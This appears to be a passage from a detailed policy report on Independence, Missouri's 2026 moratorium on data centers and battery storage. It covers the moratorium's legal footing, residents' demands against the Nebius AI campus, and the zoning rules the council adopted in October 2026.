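The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that a 32-month halt to building had taken their property and that the government owed them compensation. The court held that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking and that judges must look at the circumstances of each case. It also said that pauses of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. The Independence moratorium is shorter than that, and even a full 180-day extension would end on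 July 1, 2027, just within a year of the vote.

The moratorium is easier to challenge on procedure than on length. The zoning code is an ordinance, and it entitled owners of certain land to build a data center if they met its standards. Courts generally hold that a council cannot suspend an ordinance by resolution, because that would let it skip the legal steps for changing one. Missouri's zoning law requires a public hearing, with 15 days' published notice, before a zoning regulation takes effect, but the council voted 14 days after Stewart's proposal. A developer whom the city turned away in August could have argued that the council had in effect removed a permitted use from the code without following the required procedure.

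The city would probably have answered that the pause didn't change the code, only when staff would handle paperwork. Other Missouri cities have also used resolutions. *Missouri Moratoria* lists resolutions that paused data centers for 100 days in Peculiar in 2024 and for a year in St. Charles in 2025. The practice is common, but that doesn't mean a court would approve it.

A resolution also avoided the charter's waiting period, which would have given developers until July 16 to file if the council had passed an ordinary ordinance on July 6. An emergency ordinance would have taken effect at once and still had the force of an ordinance. St. Joseph chose an emergency ordinance two weeks later.

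In practice, the risk to Independence was small. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the moratorium, and the October ordinance, which went through hearings, soon replaced the old rules. No developer is known to have challenged the moratorium.

The reasons a local government gives for a pause can matter as much as the form the pause takes. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a paper on moratorium law across the United States, offers a model ordinance to fill common drafting gaps, including the lack of findings that courts expect. Findings are statements at the start of a measure that describe the problem and explain why the government needs time. In July, the Nodaway County Commission (2026), in northwest Missouri, drew up an order with findings about how much energy and water data centers might use. Jackson County's draft cited infrastructure, public safety and "widespread community opposition".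 Infrastructure and public safety are stronger grounds in court, because a city or county is supposed to regulate harm, and unpopularity alone is weak evidence of harm. The public summaries from Independence mention the right kinds of harm but present no evidence of them.

### Why pending projects are usually spared

States differ on when a developer acquires a vested right, which is the right to finish a project under the rules in force when it started. In many states, the developer needs a permit and must have done substantial work or spent substantial money in reliance on it. In others, a complete application is enough. Local governments often avoid the question by exempting all applications already filed.

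Nebius would have had a strong claim under either approach, since it had bought the land and started building. The city also had its own reasons to leave the project alone. If it had refused the building permits after signing the power contracts, Nebius could have brought a claim against it for breaking its promises, and IPL would still have owed IPP for the electricity.

A developer that had only filed a site plan in June had a much weaker legal case for an exemption. Under the stricter rule, the council could probably have paused that application too. Exempting it was fair to people who had followed the existing process, and it lowered the risk of a lawsuit. But it also meant the moratorium could not apply to the second data center, the only project besides Nebius that worried residents.

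### Pauses nearby

Independence was one of several places in western Missouri to act on data centers that summer. As of April 2026, *Missouri Moratoria* had found only three measures in the state, of which one was in force, one had expired and one was still pending in Jackson County. The table compares the Independence moratorium with three others. Its details come from Ingram's, KQ2's *St. Joseph City Council approves data center pause, delays Benton parking ordinance* and Bradshaw (2026), *'Just to give us a say'*.

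| | Date | Length | Vote | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson County | June 22, 2026 | 180 days | 8-0, one excused | Data centers and battery storage |
| Independence | July 6, 2026 | 180 days | Unanimous | Data centers and battery storage |
| St. Joseph | July 20, 2026 | 12 months | 8-0 | Data centers |
| Oak Grove | By August 8, 2026 | One year | – | Data centers |

The county's pause does not apply to land inside Independence. The city is in Jackson County, but the county handles zoning only in unincorporated areas, outside any city's limits. KSHB reported in the spring that the county measure would not apply to Nebius and that officials knew of no pending data center applications in their jurisdiction. *Missouri Moratoria* reports that the county's text contains no exemption for any particular project. Nebius did not need one because its campus was inside the city.

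The two measures are politically connected, however. Manny Abarca, who chairs the county legislature, said the idea of a pause was a response to what residents had told officials at a "Stop the AI Data Center" town hall in Independence, KSHB reported. The campaign against Nebius thus helped produce a pause in the unincorporated county, where nobody was known to be planning a data center. That pause came two weeks before the one in Independence, where two developers had plans. During those two weeks, a company shut out of the unincorporated county could still have applied by right in Independence.

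The lengths reflect different views of what a pause is for. Smith originally proposed 120 days for the county because he wanted time to consult experts and write rules without losing projects that might benefit the county. In St. Joseph, many residents asked for 18 months and a citizens' advisory committee. The council settled on 12 months after council member Gary Wilkinson argued that the ordinance needed a clear timeline. The council also agreed to discuss the committee at a later session.

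St. Charles, near St. Louis, is a useful comparison for judging whether 180 days is enough. Its one-year pause began in August 2025, after residents opposed a roughly $1 billion data center called Project Cumulus. The developer withdrew before the council voted. Staff then drafted rules that would have effectively banned data centers as a main use of land, but the planning commission put the rules on hold, and the city had adopted no permanent replacement by late April 2026, eight months into the pause. Independence passed its zoning rules in only three months, but its task was easier because it was setting terms for data centers, while St. Charles was considering whether to allow them at all.

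## What opponents asked for and what they got

Residents asked for a halt long before the council discussed one. While Rory Rowland was still mayor, the online petition *Stop the Massive Nebius Data Center in Independence, MO* called on the city and county to stop all approvals and site work until they had completed a full environmental study and held public hearings. It also asked officials to disclose the power source, air quality modeling, water data and noise studies. Jared Fears, then a council member, replied on the page that the city was gathering details and would share them. The city later published the power plant's fuel and the water estimates. Site work continued, and no full environmental study appears to have followed.

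### The G.U.A.R.D. Alliance

By June 2026, people living near the site had formed the Independence G.U.A.R.D. (Guardians United Against Reckless Development) Alliance. Its leader is Daniel Moorehead, the IT manager whose home on Bly Road is beside the campus. *United in Opposition* (LeBeau, 2026) reports that Moorehead and his wife came across construction trucks in November 2025, while training for a 5-kilometer race. Nebius completed its purchase of the land in December. Moorehead first grasped the size of the project at an open house, where some of his questions went unanswered.

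He had not followed local politics closely before then. "This is not by choice I'm here, but it came to my front door," he told LeBeau. He said people who only vote on Election Day have already missed perhaps a hundred chances to influence a decision.

LeBeau describes the Alliance as a neighborhood group that wants better communication between the city and its residents. Ledonne, in *Independence residents call for data center moratorium to pause hyperscale AI development*, presents it as another way for neighbors to try to block the campus. It seems to have had both aims. Moorehead said that members' reasons for joining included the environment, jobs and national security. (The site is a couple of miles from the Lake City Ammunition Plant, according to KCUR, which may explain some of the concern about security.)

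Opponents had such different reasons that they could agree on stopping Nebius more easily than on terms for accepting the campus. Some didn't want terms at all. Rachel Gonzalez, a leader of the larger Facebook group, told The Kansas City Defender before the March vote that no amount of money could make the deal worthwhile for Independence.

### The demands in June

The Alliance set out its demands at a town hall on June 2, where dozens of residents heard from attorneys. Its other options looked poor by then, because a judge had blocked the referendum and the petition to recall John Perkins was 359 verified signatures short, although organizers had ten more days to collect them. Nebius had broken ground three weeks before the town hall while residents protested outside the construction fence, as Keegan reported in *Nebius breaks ground on 45 acre AI data center in Independence*.

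The Alliance wanted a moratorium that would pause both future proposals and construction of the Nebius campus. Moorehead called this "a political situation" and said city hall had "rolled out a red carpet for data centers in this valley". The council could pause future proposals fairly easily because it writes the zoning rules. To pause construction, it would have had to interfere with a project it had already promised to supply with power.

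Speakers at the June 15 council meeting asked for something different. According to Govly, they wanted:

- a one-year moratorium on the $6.26 billion Nebius tax abatement
- independent environmental and financial reviews
- community benefits that the city could enforce
- more public input

They also complained about past deals that had cost taxpayers heavily and about nondisclosure agreements that council members had signed. Govly's summary does not name the speakers, so some or all of them may have been from outside the Alliance.

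The city could have met these demands and still let Nebius build. For example, the speakers wanted a way to hold the company to promises like those in its community benefits plan.

A one-year suspension of the abatement would have raised little money by itself. Missouri taxes property based on what is there on January 1. In Palmer's *Q&A*, John Sutter, the company's vice president of public affairs, said in April that he expected the first building to have its roof on by the end of 2026 and to start serving customers in the third quarter of 2027. Most of the expensive equipment would therefore arrive too late to be taxed during a suspension that began in June 2026. The full tax on all the buildings would be about $25 million a year, so one building's quarter share would be about $6 million, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the whole abatement. The suspension would have been more useful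 for giving the reviews time or pressing Nebius to renegotiate.

### The response to the moratorium

Three days after the July 6 vote, Palmer reported that opponents called the moratorium "a good start" but wished it went further. The resolution fell furthest short of the Alliance's request on the Nebius site. It also fell short on Patmos, which had almost certainly applied before the vote.

The table compares the June demands with what followed. It includes the zoning rules of October 5 because some demands were about how the city would treat later projects.

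| Demand | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause future proposals (June 2) | Partly granted | The city stopped taking new applications for 180 days, but projects already submitted could continue. |
| Pause construction at Nebius (June 2) | Refused by the council | The moratorium exempted the campus. The Alliance sued in August, and the outcome of the October hearing is unclear. |
| Suspend the Nebius abatement for a year (June 15) | Refused | The council left the March agreement in place. |
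| Independent environmental and financial reviews (June 15) | Refused | The city promised to review its rules for future projects, not the Nebius campus. |
| Enforceable community benefits (June 15) | Refused for Nebius | The company's plan remained nonbinding. In August the council considered requiring agreements from future companies that receive incentives. |
| More public input (June 15) | Partly granted | The October rules require a council vote on data centers above 5 MW. The council did not reopen the Nebius decision. |

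"Refused" here means that the council did not do what the speakers asked. It doesn't appear to have voted separately on each demand.

The city could have granted the request for independent reviews at little legal risk. No general Missouri law requires an environmental study before a city approves a large private project, so Independence would have had to commission one or persuade Nebius to pay for it. It could have done either without stopping work. The cost-benefit analysis behind the tax agreement came from a law firm working for the city, and the sound study came from Nebius. A second opinion on noise would have been especially useful while the company was still designing the later buildings.

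Opponents gained more public input than the Nebius site alone suggests. The council must now vote on the use of suitably zoned land for a large data center, which it did not have to do before October. The referendum campaign had wanted residents to vote on projects themselves, and they still cannot. Bradshaw reported that by August a resident of nearby Blue Springs was pushing for a public vote on future proposals there.

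In August, after the moratorium passed, Moorehead asked the council to delay and strengthen its draft zoning rules, and the council postponed its decision until September, according to Ledonne.

Residents also got a few smaller changes directly from Nebius. Sutter said neighbors had complained about dust and the company was arranging for more water trucks on the site. Nebius changed the building's colors and exterior after a member of its community panel criticized the early designs. Sutter also said the company would plant native trees, as council members had suggested. These changes may make the campus somewhat easier to live beside, but none affects its size or when Nebius builds it.

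### Who wanted construction to continue

The campus had supporters, notably construction unions, who would have lost work or revenue if the council had stopped it. KSHB reported that residents on both sides packed a council meeting on the project before the abatement vote. Sutter said that union labor would do at least 85 percent of the work and that all nine contracts Nebius had awarded by April 22 went to local union shops. He expected about 400 electricians on the site at the peak. A six-month halt beginning in July would have come just as crews were due to start putting up steel.

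The state government supported the campus too. In the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Nebius breaks ground on gigawatt-scale AI factory in Independence*, Governor Mike Kehoe said the investment would create good jobs and support local schools and businesses.

There is much less evidence of organized opposition to the moratorium that the council passed. Unions and businesses had little reason to fight it, because it did not affect the Nebius jobs. Officials also presented such pauses as modest. Manny Abarca, who chairs the Jackson County legislature, described the county's version as "pressing pause—not stopping progress", according to KSHB's *Jackson County Legislature approves 180 day moratorium*. The silence of unions and businesses is therefore poor evidence that they would have accepted the Alliance's version.

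Another criticism is that a pause does too little on its own. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published three weeks after the vote, argues that moratoriums may quiet local resistance for a while but won't slow projects already underway. It says governments need to use the time to gather data, become more transparent and work with residents and industry. The speakers on June 15 had asked Independence for much of this.

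### Whether the city could have stopped Nebius

In practice, the council probably could have paused construction, because city staff could have refused the building permits that Nebius presumably still needed.

This made Independence different from Birmingham, Alabama, where residents also hoped a moratorium would halt a Nebius data center. According to BirminghamWatch, city officials there decided that the company did not need the city's approval for the switching station and substation that would serve the 300 MW project. The moratorium disappointed the data center's opponents there as well.

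A halt in Independence might not have survived in court. Nebius was building by right, so it could have asked a judge for a writ of mandamus, and it would have had a stronger case than the residents who failed to get one for their referendum.

The city would have had a stronger case for stopping work over a specific violation, such as unsafe wiring or uncontrolled runoff, but that order would have lasted only until Nebius fixed the problem. The Alliance wanted a pause because it thought the city should never have approved the project this way, and a building inspector can't stop work for that reason.

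Power contracts made a general halt even riskier. Palmer reported in March that IPL was required to start supplying the site with power later in 2026. Nebius had agreed to pay for electricity even if it didn't use it, but it could have argued that it owed nothing while the city was stopping it from finishing the building. IPL might then have had to pay its outside suppliers without Nebius's payments to cover the bill.

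The tax agreement contains a similar problem. It penalizes a 90-day stoppage by requiring payments equal to the full tax, so a halt that began on July 6 would have triggered the penalty in early October. A court would be very unlikely to let the city collect extra money because of a stoppage the city had ordered.

The council approved the abatement as part of a lease and bond deal. If Nebius had already signed, suspending the abatement without the company's consent would have risked a claim for breach of contract. The US Constitution also limits laws that impair contracts, although courts allow some exceptions. The city could have asked Nebius to accept a delay or new terms, but the company had little reason to agree.

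A quarter of the $6.6 billion for land and buildings is $1.65 billion. If Nebius had borrowed that much at 8 percent interest, an idle building would have cost it roughly $66 million over six months, more than three-quarters of the city's general fund. The true financing cost would probably have been lower, because the company had spent only part of the money by July, but lost sales could have added much more. A court might also have awarded nothing for a short halt. Still, the council was already cutting services and had good reason not to take the chance.

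Other cities have avoided this risk similarly. The moratorium in Charlotte, North Carolina, lets approved projects continue, along with those that had submitted "full and complete applications" before it began, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a growing range of legal challenges available to developers.

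Steve Jeffrey, a St. Louis attorney who represents more than a dozen clients fighting data centers in Missouri, suggested a way around the contract problem at the June 2 town hall. He told Ledonne that a judge can void a city's approval of a project or a tax abatement if residents document enough violations of the Sunshine Law, the state's open meetings and records law. The city would then be free of the approvals without having to break a contract.

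This is a better argument than asking the council to ignore its contracts, but it has two weaknesses. To void a decision, a judge has to find that the public interest in enforcing the law outweighs the public interest in keeping the decision, and that finding becomes harder to make as Nebius builds more. The law also doesn't let judges void decisions to issue bonds in this way if there has been a public hearing on them. The council held a hearing on the Nebius incentives in February, so the tax agreement was probably the safest of the city's approvals.

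The power contracts look more open to legal challenge because the council reviewed them in closed session in November 2025. The city said its closed sessions were lawful, and the nondisclosure agreements don't prove otherwise. Residents would need to show that the council privately discussed or decided something that the law required it to handle in public. Even then, the council could probably vote on the contracts again in an open meeting. Residents would have another chance to persuade the council, though the result would be hard to predict. Only two of the five members who approved the tax breaks remain, but Mayor Kevin King and Cody Atkinson, who joined the council in April, have also broadly supported the campus.

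The council may have more bargaining power over the later stages. If Nebius asks IPL for the 400 MW that the city's plan does not cover, the council can demand binding community benefits or independent noise monitoring in return. Nebius could avoid that negotiation by generating the extra power on site.

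## The zoning rules adopted in October 2026

The council had much more freedom to regulate future developers than to regulate Nebius. On October 5, 2026, it adopted zoning rules for data centers and battery storage that staff had drafted as UDO Amendment 80. Any new data center that draws more than 5 MW now needs the council's approval.

### From the first draft to the vote

According to Govly, the draft that the Planning Commission took up on July 14 already included standards that varied with a facility's size, setbacks (minimum distances from lot lines or other uses), and controls on noise and lighting. Developers would also have to prepare a decommissioning plan, which explains how the owner will remove equipment and clean up the site after it closes, and back it with a financial guarantee. Such a guarantee, usually a bond or a letter of credit, lets a city pay for the work if the owner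 has gone bankrupt.

People who testified questioned whether the rules went far enough and whether the city could enforce them. They also wanted more detailed categories of data center, especially for newer types such as AI training facilities. The commission voted unanimously to strengthen the financial guarantee and the notice to neighbors, then voted 6-2 against recommending the amendment because members thought they had too little information. Members still had reason to improve the draft, since the council could adopt it over their objection. In 2024 the commission had backed the previous data center amendment 5-0, although that one added no standards.

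City Manager Troy Anderson told Ledonne that the revised draft came out on Friday, August 14. It was on the council's agenda the following Monday, so members and residents had a weekend to read it. Daniel Moorehead of the G.U.A.R.D. Alliance asked the council to wait and add more protections. "We have plenty of time to work on those things," he said. The moratorium had 138 days left. The council put off the decision until September. Govly's *City Council Meeting 8/17/26* (2026) lists the data center rules among several ordinances the council postponed that night for further review.

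The vote was then delayed again, to October 5. The reason is unclear, but the council may have had only one of its two regular meetings in September because the first Monday was Labor Day.

The rules passed 6-0, with one seat empty after the recall of John Perkins five weeks earlier. The blog Tony's Kansas City suggested that the members feared being recalled too. That may have influenced the vote, but the council had also approved the moratorium unanimously, before Perkins lost his seat. Like the moratorium, the new rules exempted Nebius, which made them easier to support.

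### What the council adopted

The final rules require council approval before anyone can build a "major" data center, defined as one with an electrical load above five megawatts, according to the KCTV5 report that Tony's Kansas City quoted. The rules also cover battery storage, as Palmer reported.

The approval is most likely a special use permit, as Brice Stewart suggested in June. It is less certain which of the other proposals were adopted. The table separates the two drafts from the adopted rules. A dash means the published account of that draft doesn't mention the subject.

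| Subject | Draft of July 14 | Draft of August 17 | Adopted October 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approval | – | – | Required above 5 MW |
| Distance from neighbors | Setbacks, length not reported | 500 feet for large data centers | Not confirmed |
| Cooling | – | Closed loop | Not confirmed |
| Community benefit agreement | – | Required if the company receives incentives | Not confirmed |
| Notice to neighbors | Strengthened by the commission | Within one mile, 15 days before the neighborhood meeting | Not confirmed |
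| Noise and lighting | Controls, limits not reported | – | Not confirmed |
| Decommissioning | Plan with a financial guarantee, strengthened by the commission | – | Not confirmed |
| Battery storage | Included | Included | Included, terms not confirmed |

Most of the August proposals probably survived in some form. Anderson called the revised draft "a pretty good fit", and over the next seven weeks residents pressed the council to make it stricter. But Anderson also expected objections "on either side", and developers may have won changes too. The text of the ordinance would show which proposals were kept or changed.

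### What counts as major

Five megawatts is a low threshold. At the city's ratio of 2 kilowatts per home, it equals the demand of 2,500 homes, or about 2 percent of what Independence uses now. In Kansas, Evergy's special contract terms for large customers start at 75 MW. Ledonne described the August draft's distance rule as applying to large data centers, "often referred to as hyperscale". If "large" in August meant the same as "major" in October, the rule covers data centers far smaller than those the industry calls hyperscale.

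Power is a better measure than floor area for this purpose. Based on the published floor areas for the Nebius campus, 5 MW of equipment would fit in about 13,000 to 16,000 square feet, roughly the size of a chain drugstore. A floor-area threshold could easily have missed a building that size, even though its cooling equipment and generators would be much larger than a drugstore's.

The effect of the threshold depends on whether the city counts cooling and other overhead, which add about 30 percent to the computing load in the Patmos plans. If it does, a data center becomes major at about 3.8 MW of computers. If it doesn't, a developer could install 5 MW of computers and draw 6.5 MW without a council vote.

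A developer might also try to split a project into smaller buildings. Ten neighboring buildings of 4.9 MW each would draw 49 MW, nearly as much as the Patmos project at full size, but none would count as major on its own. An ordinance could prevent this by adding up the load of all buildings on connected land or under common ownership. Even without this rule, the developer would have trouble hiding the scheme, because all ten buildings would need power from the city's utility.

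Smaller data centers can probably still proceed by right if they meet the standards for their size. This makes sense for a hospital's server room or a small web hosting firm, which the old definition put in the same category as an 800 MW campus. But it also means that the Community Development Director decides on a 4 MW data center, and the written standards are the neighbors' only protection.

Engineers measure a battery site by both its power and the energy it can store. A 5 MW battery that runs for four hours, for example, holds 20 megawatt-hours. Stored energy matters more for a fire because it determines how many cells could burn. The July draft covered safety, but the 5 MW threshold appears only in accounts of the data center rules, and it is unclear whether the council must also approve large battery sites.

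### A 17.5 MW project under the new rules

Suppose a company wants to convert a warehouse on 26 acres of industrial land into a 17.5 MW data center. It applies on January 4, 2027, the first working day after the moratorium is due to end. The size matches the first phase of the Patmos project, but the Patmos developer almost certainly applied before the moratorium. The steps below assume that the council's approval takes the form of a special use permit and that the August proposals remained in the adopted rules.

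1. The company meets city staff, who confirm that the project is major. It can probably do this during the moratorium, because the meeting comes before the application.
2. It writes to everyone within a mile of the site and holds a neighborhood meeting at least 15 days later. If it mails the letters on January 4, it can hold the meeting on January 19.
3. It files the application and pays the $1,500 fee. Staff check that the application is complete. If anything is missing, they take it out of the review cycle, and the company has 60 days to fix it before the application counts as withdrawn, according to the City of Independence.
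4. Staff check the plans against the fixed standards, including the 500-foot distance and closed-loop cooling. The director may ask for changes before the case goes on the Planning Commission's agenda.
5. The commission holds a hearing, after at least 15 days' notice, and makes a recommendation.
6. The council holds its own hearing. It weighs the eleven factors in the code and can approve the permit, attach conditions or refuse it.
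7. If the council approves, the company has 12 months to obtain a building permit. If the council refuses, the company must wait a year before trying again with much the same project.

In 2024, the council voted on the data center amendment 41 days after the commission's hearing. If this application moved at the same speed after about a month of staff review, the council might vote in late March. A contested case could take much longer, as the Patmos lease did before the council approved it in December.

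Before the moratorium, the same company would have needed only the staff's approval of its site plan, without either hearing. It would have had to write to neighbors only if the site was within 185 feet of residential zoning.

If the 26-acre site is square, extending notice from 185 feet to a mile beyond its boundary would increase the surrounding area covered from about 20 acres to about 2,500 acres, or 4 square miles. Dawn Hahnfeld, who learned about Nebius from the crews grading the land next to her home, would have received a letter under the wider notice, and so would people well beyond her road.

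A council vote also lets the city consider electricity in the zoning decision. The director's four tests for a site plan don't cover the city's power supply, but the factors for a special use permit include the load on public facilities. A 17.5 MW data center would add about 8 percent to the city's current demand. The council could cap the load at 17.5 MW as a condition of approval, so the company would need another vote to expand. It could also limit generator tests to certain hours or require the company to pay for independent noise measurements.

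If the company wanted only 4.5 MW, it would probably avoid steps 5 and 6. Some developers may therefore prefer a smaller project to a larger one that the council could refuse.

### Whether 500 feet is enough

Moorehead told Ledonne in August that the draft was "a far cry better" than the existing rules, but that the city needed "to go a full measure forward". He wanted more protection for people who live near industrial sites. The draft's most direct protection was a rule keeping large data centers 500 feet from homes, schools, parks, playgrounds, daycares, nursing homes, hospitals and places of worship.

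How much that rule protects residents depends on where the city starts measuring. If it measures from the property line, the Nebius site would have failed, because Hahnfeld lives a couple of hundred feet away. If it measures from the building, a developer with a large site can comply by leaving the edges empty. On a square site of 398 acres, a 500-foot strip inside the boundary would still leave about 230 acres for construction, so the rule would have limited where Nebius could build on the land but would not have kept it from building there.

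Distance reduces noise only moderately. One of the backup generators that Patmos plans would produce about 67 decibels at 500 feet with nothing blocking the sound, which is somewhat louder than conversation. Lowering that by 20 decibels would take 5,000 feet, more than the width of the Nebius site. Sound from a long row of cooling fans also fades more slowly at first than sound from a single machine. Walls and enclosures usually achieve the same reduction for less money, so a longer setback would help neighbors less than a strict noise limit at the property line.

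That makes the noise controls in the July draft more important than the setback, but the published accounts don't give the limits. A good limit would cover low-frequency hum, which residents had raised in their petition against Nebius. Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which imitate human hearing by discounting low-frequency sounds. The weighting subtracts about 26 decibels from a 63-hertz tone, so a data center could meet an ordinary limit and still produce a hum that people notice indoors at night.

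The 500-foot distance rule would be hard to waive if the council adopted it as a use standard, an extra requirement that applies to a particular use. The city code prohibits variances from use standards, according to the City of Independence's *Ord. No. 19550* (2024). A developer 480 feet from a house could not ask for a hardship exception, so the council would have to amend the code to allow the project.

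### Enforcement

The people who doubted in July that the city could enforce the rules had reason to worry, because Independence was already cutting services. No detailed public reply from the city has emerged. Anderson defended the draft in general terms in August and said he was more concerned about whether the city's utilities could support growth.

Some of the rules are easy to enforce. The city can check distances and cooling designs in the plans before it issues a building permit. Because it runs its own electric utility, it can also check the meter to see whether a data center has passed 5 MW. Most cities would have to ask a separate utility for that information.

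Noise is harder because it continues for as long as the building operates, and it can get worse as fans wear out or the owner adds equipment. The council can revoke a special use permit after a hearing, but that could close a building worth more than $100 million, so the council would probably hesitate to do it over a few decibels. Fines that rise with each violation would be a more credible threat. Smaller data centers built by right would have no special use permit, so the city would have to rely on fines and ordinary code enforcement.

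The financial guarantee for decommissioning avoids some of these difficulties because the city gets the security before the building opens. But a 2027 estimate of the removal cost could be far too low by 2047, so the owner should have to update it regularly. Guarantees are more useful for battery sites than for most data centers, because removing damaged lithium-ion batteries is expensive and dangerous, while an empty data center can go back to being a warehouse. The money would cover clearing the site but would not help IPL if a customer left it with a long power contract.

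### Whether the categories are too coarse

A 6 MW data center and an 800 MW campus both count as major, but the council can treat them very differently when deciding on permits. The breadth of the category matters more for fixed standards. For example, a 500-foot setback may be excessive for a quiet 6 MW building but too short for a campus with hundreds of fans. The July draft tied its standards to size, which would solve part of this problem if the final rules have enough tiers.

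A separate category for AI training would be harder to justify. The noise, traffic and construction that neighbors experience depend more on the equipment than on what the computers calculate. Companies can use many of the same chips to train a model one month and answer users' questions the next, so the city would struggle to check which category a building belonged in. The one distinctive effect of training is that the power load can swing quickly when thousands of chips start and stop together, and IPL can deal with that in its contract with the customer.

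### Cooling and community benefits

The August draft said data centers should use closed-loop cooling, which addressed a common worry about water. That may be the wrong priority for Independence, which has plenty of water but is short of generating capacity. The 17.5 MW Patmos design evaporates up to 10,000 gallons a day, less than 0.05 percent of what the city's main treatment plant produces. If a fully closed system needed even 5 percent more electricity, it would add almost 0.9 MW, the demand of about 440 homes. It would be better to let the council weigh water use against electricity use for each project.

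The rule on community benefit agreements responded to the city's failure to make the Nebius benefits plan binding in its contracts. Under the August draft, any company that took local, state or federal incentives would have to sign an agreement covering workforce development, local hiring goals, partnerships with schools and contributions to public infrastructure.

The trigger for an agreement is very broad. A company that turned down a local abatement would still have to sign an agreement if it used Missouri's sales tax exemption for data centers. Depending on the definition, ordinary federal tax deductions for new equipment might count too. But the draft as reported set no minimum for what a company must offer, and a hiring "goal" is less binding than a quota, so the value of each agreement would depend on how well the council negotiated.

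The requirement could also be vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that when a government demands money as a condition of a land use permit, the demand must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. Requiring a company to pay for a road that its construction trucks will damage would easily pass that test, but requiring a contribution to school programs might not. The city could respond that companies can avoid the requirement by declining incentives. That argument is good for abatements the city grants, but weaker for a state tax exemption.

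### The moratorium after October 5

The new rules did not end the moratorium. Palmer said a week after the vote that it was still in effect, and the city had always planned to review more than zoning.

Unless the council declared an emergency, the charter's waiting period kept the new rules from taking effect until October 16. If the moratorium had not stayed in place, developers could have applied under the old rules before then.

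The case for the pause was weaker after mid-October, because large projects then needed the council's approval whether developers applied in November or January. The moratorium made the most difference to data centers under 5 MW, which could otherwise probably have gone ahead by right. These projects worried residents least, and the council could have let them apply early. The pause still had a clearer purpose for battery sites, because fire rules matter so much for them and the city had promised to review those rules.

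As of early December, there was no known proposal to extend the moratorium or end it early. The City of Independence had said only that it could extend the moratorium if it needed more time. The moratorium expires on January 2. If the council keeps to its usual schedule, its last regular meeting before then is on December 21.
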